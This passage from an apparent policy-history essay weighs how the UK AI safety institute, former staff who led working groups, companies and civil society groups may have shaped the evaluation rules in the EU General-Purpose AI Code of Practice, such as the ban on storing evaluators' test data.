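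The paper is also evidence of what at least some people close to the drafting had read. Thurnherr and colleagues link to the UK institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, which contains the closest match to the code's ban on storing test data. They also link to the institute's principles for safeguard evaluation, four months before the code gained a separate rule on that subject. The paper has eight authors, so Ziosi may not have chosen either link. Still, the links make it hard to believe that nobody leading the work on evaluations knew of these documents by the time of the final text. This makes it somewhat more likely that the principles influenced Appendix 3.3, though the rival explanations still fit the evidence about as well.

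### Companies and civil society groups

In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given after the code came out, Siméon Campos (2025) counted more than ten workshops between the drafters and model providers. Campos, who founded the AI risk management non-profit SaferAI, also reported that all the Western developers of the most advanced models had taken part.

These companies argued against compulsory outside testing, but they could also explain what they already did. Campos thought evaluation was one of the areas where companies were most advanced, and that the code would mainly make them test more systematically and before release. If that is right, much of what is in the evaluation rules could have come from the signatories.

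Civil society groups mostly pushed for stricter rules. The think tank Interface, for example, pushed for stricter rules on outside evaluators. The Ada Lovelace Institute argued that a general-purpose model is like an engine used in many different cars, so safety standards for the engine protect people in all of them. According to Campos, METR and RAND also took part in the process, so METR could have explained its testing guidelines directly to the drafters, and RAND could have explained its security levels. The second and third drafts named RAND's SL3 level, but Campos noted that the final text describes an equivalent level of protection without naming SL3.

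Campos is not a neutral observer, because SaferAI advises governments, companies and AI safety institutes, and Campos regards the code as a major success that improved on SaferAI's own risk management framework. The field was small enough that one organisation could advise an institute, publish a rival framework and follow the code closely enough to explain it to other specialists a month after publication.

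The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025) gives a similarly broad list of contributors. It names model providers, smaller companies, academics, AI safety experts, rightsholders and civil society groups, but not foreign public bodies. Staff from the UK or US institute might come under "AI safety experts", or they might have commented only as observers or not at all, so the list doesn't show whether either institute sent a response.

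### What a former employee brings

The careers of Zacherl and Rajkumar are the best argument that the UK institute influenced the code. The institute kept many details of its methods confidential, so unpublished lessons were most likely to reach Brussels through a person. Someone who had built one of its teams would know which tests had failed, how long the work had taken and what companies had been reluctant to provide. That person could base a rule on this experience without consulting the institute's publications.

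This would also explain why the code resembles the institute's practice in places but rarely shares its wording. A former official can't cite confidential work and doesn't copy phrases when writing from memory. The institute didn't need to persuade the drafters from outside, because Zacherl was one of only three people leading the group on evaluations. The short deadline for the first draft also gave the drafters' own experience more weight.

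But the UK institute had also learned its methods from other people. Geoffrey Irving, whom it announced as a research director in February 2024, had led an AI safety team at Google DeepMind. Another research director, Chris Summerfield, was a professor at Oxford. The code's chairs observed that the institute had recruited experts from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The US institute hired Paul Christiano, who had founded the research centre from which METR later separated.

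Zacherl and Rajkumar also brought knowledge from earlier jobs. Zacherl had worked on simulated environments at DeepMind before joining the institute, and the code lists "simulations" among its evaluation methods. Building an environment to train agents differs from testing a dangerous model, but the skills overlap. Rajkumar had been a researcher at Mila, where Bengio was scientific director. Rajkumar, Bengio, Anderljung and Reuel had also written together on AI governance before the drafting began, so they didn't depend on the institute to learn each other's ideas.

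The drafters' careers are even less informative because of how the AI Office chose them. Campos said "there aren't that many people who know about frontier AI", and by 2024 the UK institute was one of the few places where someone could gain experience of testing the most advanced models for a government. If the AI Office was looking for experts in evaluation, it would probably have found former institute staff among the best candidates, even if the institute had no influence on the resulting rules. Zacherl's appointment therefore shows that the institute's ideas had a route into the drafting, but it is weak evidence of which ideas, if any, the drafters took from the institute.

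If a rule in the code matched a practice that only the institute used, Zacherl's time there would explain the rule much better than Zacherl's general expertise would. An example would be an unusual internal rule for deciding when a model needed a second round of tests, if it appeared in the code before anyone had published it. None of the code's evaluation rules is known to have come from such a practice.

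Comparing the working groups is another way to separate them. If former staff carried the institute's methods into the code, the closest matches should be in the parts they led. But the first draft's list of methods, from Zacherl's group, left out agent evaluations, the speciality of the team Zacherl had helped to build. Rajkumar's group relied openly on RAND and NIST for its security rules. The closest match with the institute's work, the ban on storing outside evaluators' test data, entered the code through the rules on outside assessment, which belonged to Working Group 4, the only one of the three with no former institute staff among its leaders.

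This comparison counts against the idea that the institute's former staff were the main route for its influence. The test is rough because it relies heavily on one close match, and the groups could easily have exchanged suggestions. Zacherl might have proposed the ban to Working Group 4, or that group's leaders might have read the institute's paper, which was public by then.

The drafters' records could show which of these happened. When the European Commission set up the process, it promised to keep minutes of the provider workshops and share them with all plenary participants. Those minutes might show whether a company asked for a rule before it appeared in a draft. For the ban on storing test data, the working group's notes from late November and December 2024 would be more useful, as would an account from Schaake, Anderljung or Reuel of who suggested the ban.
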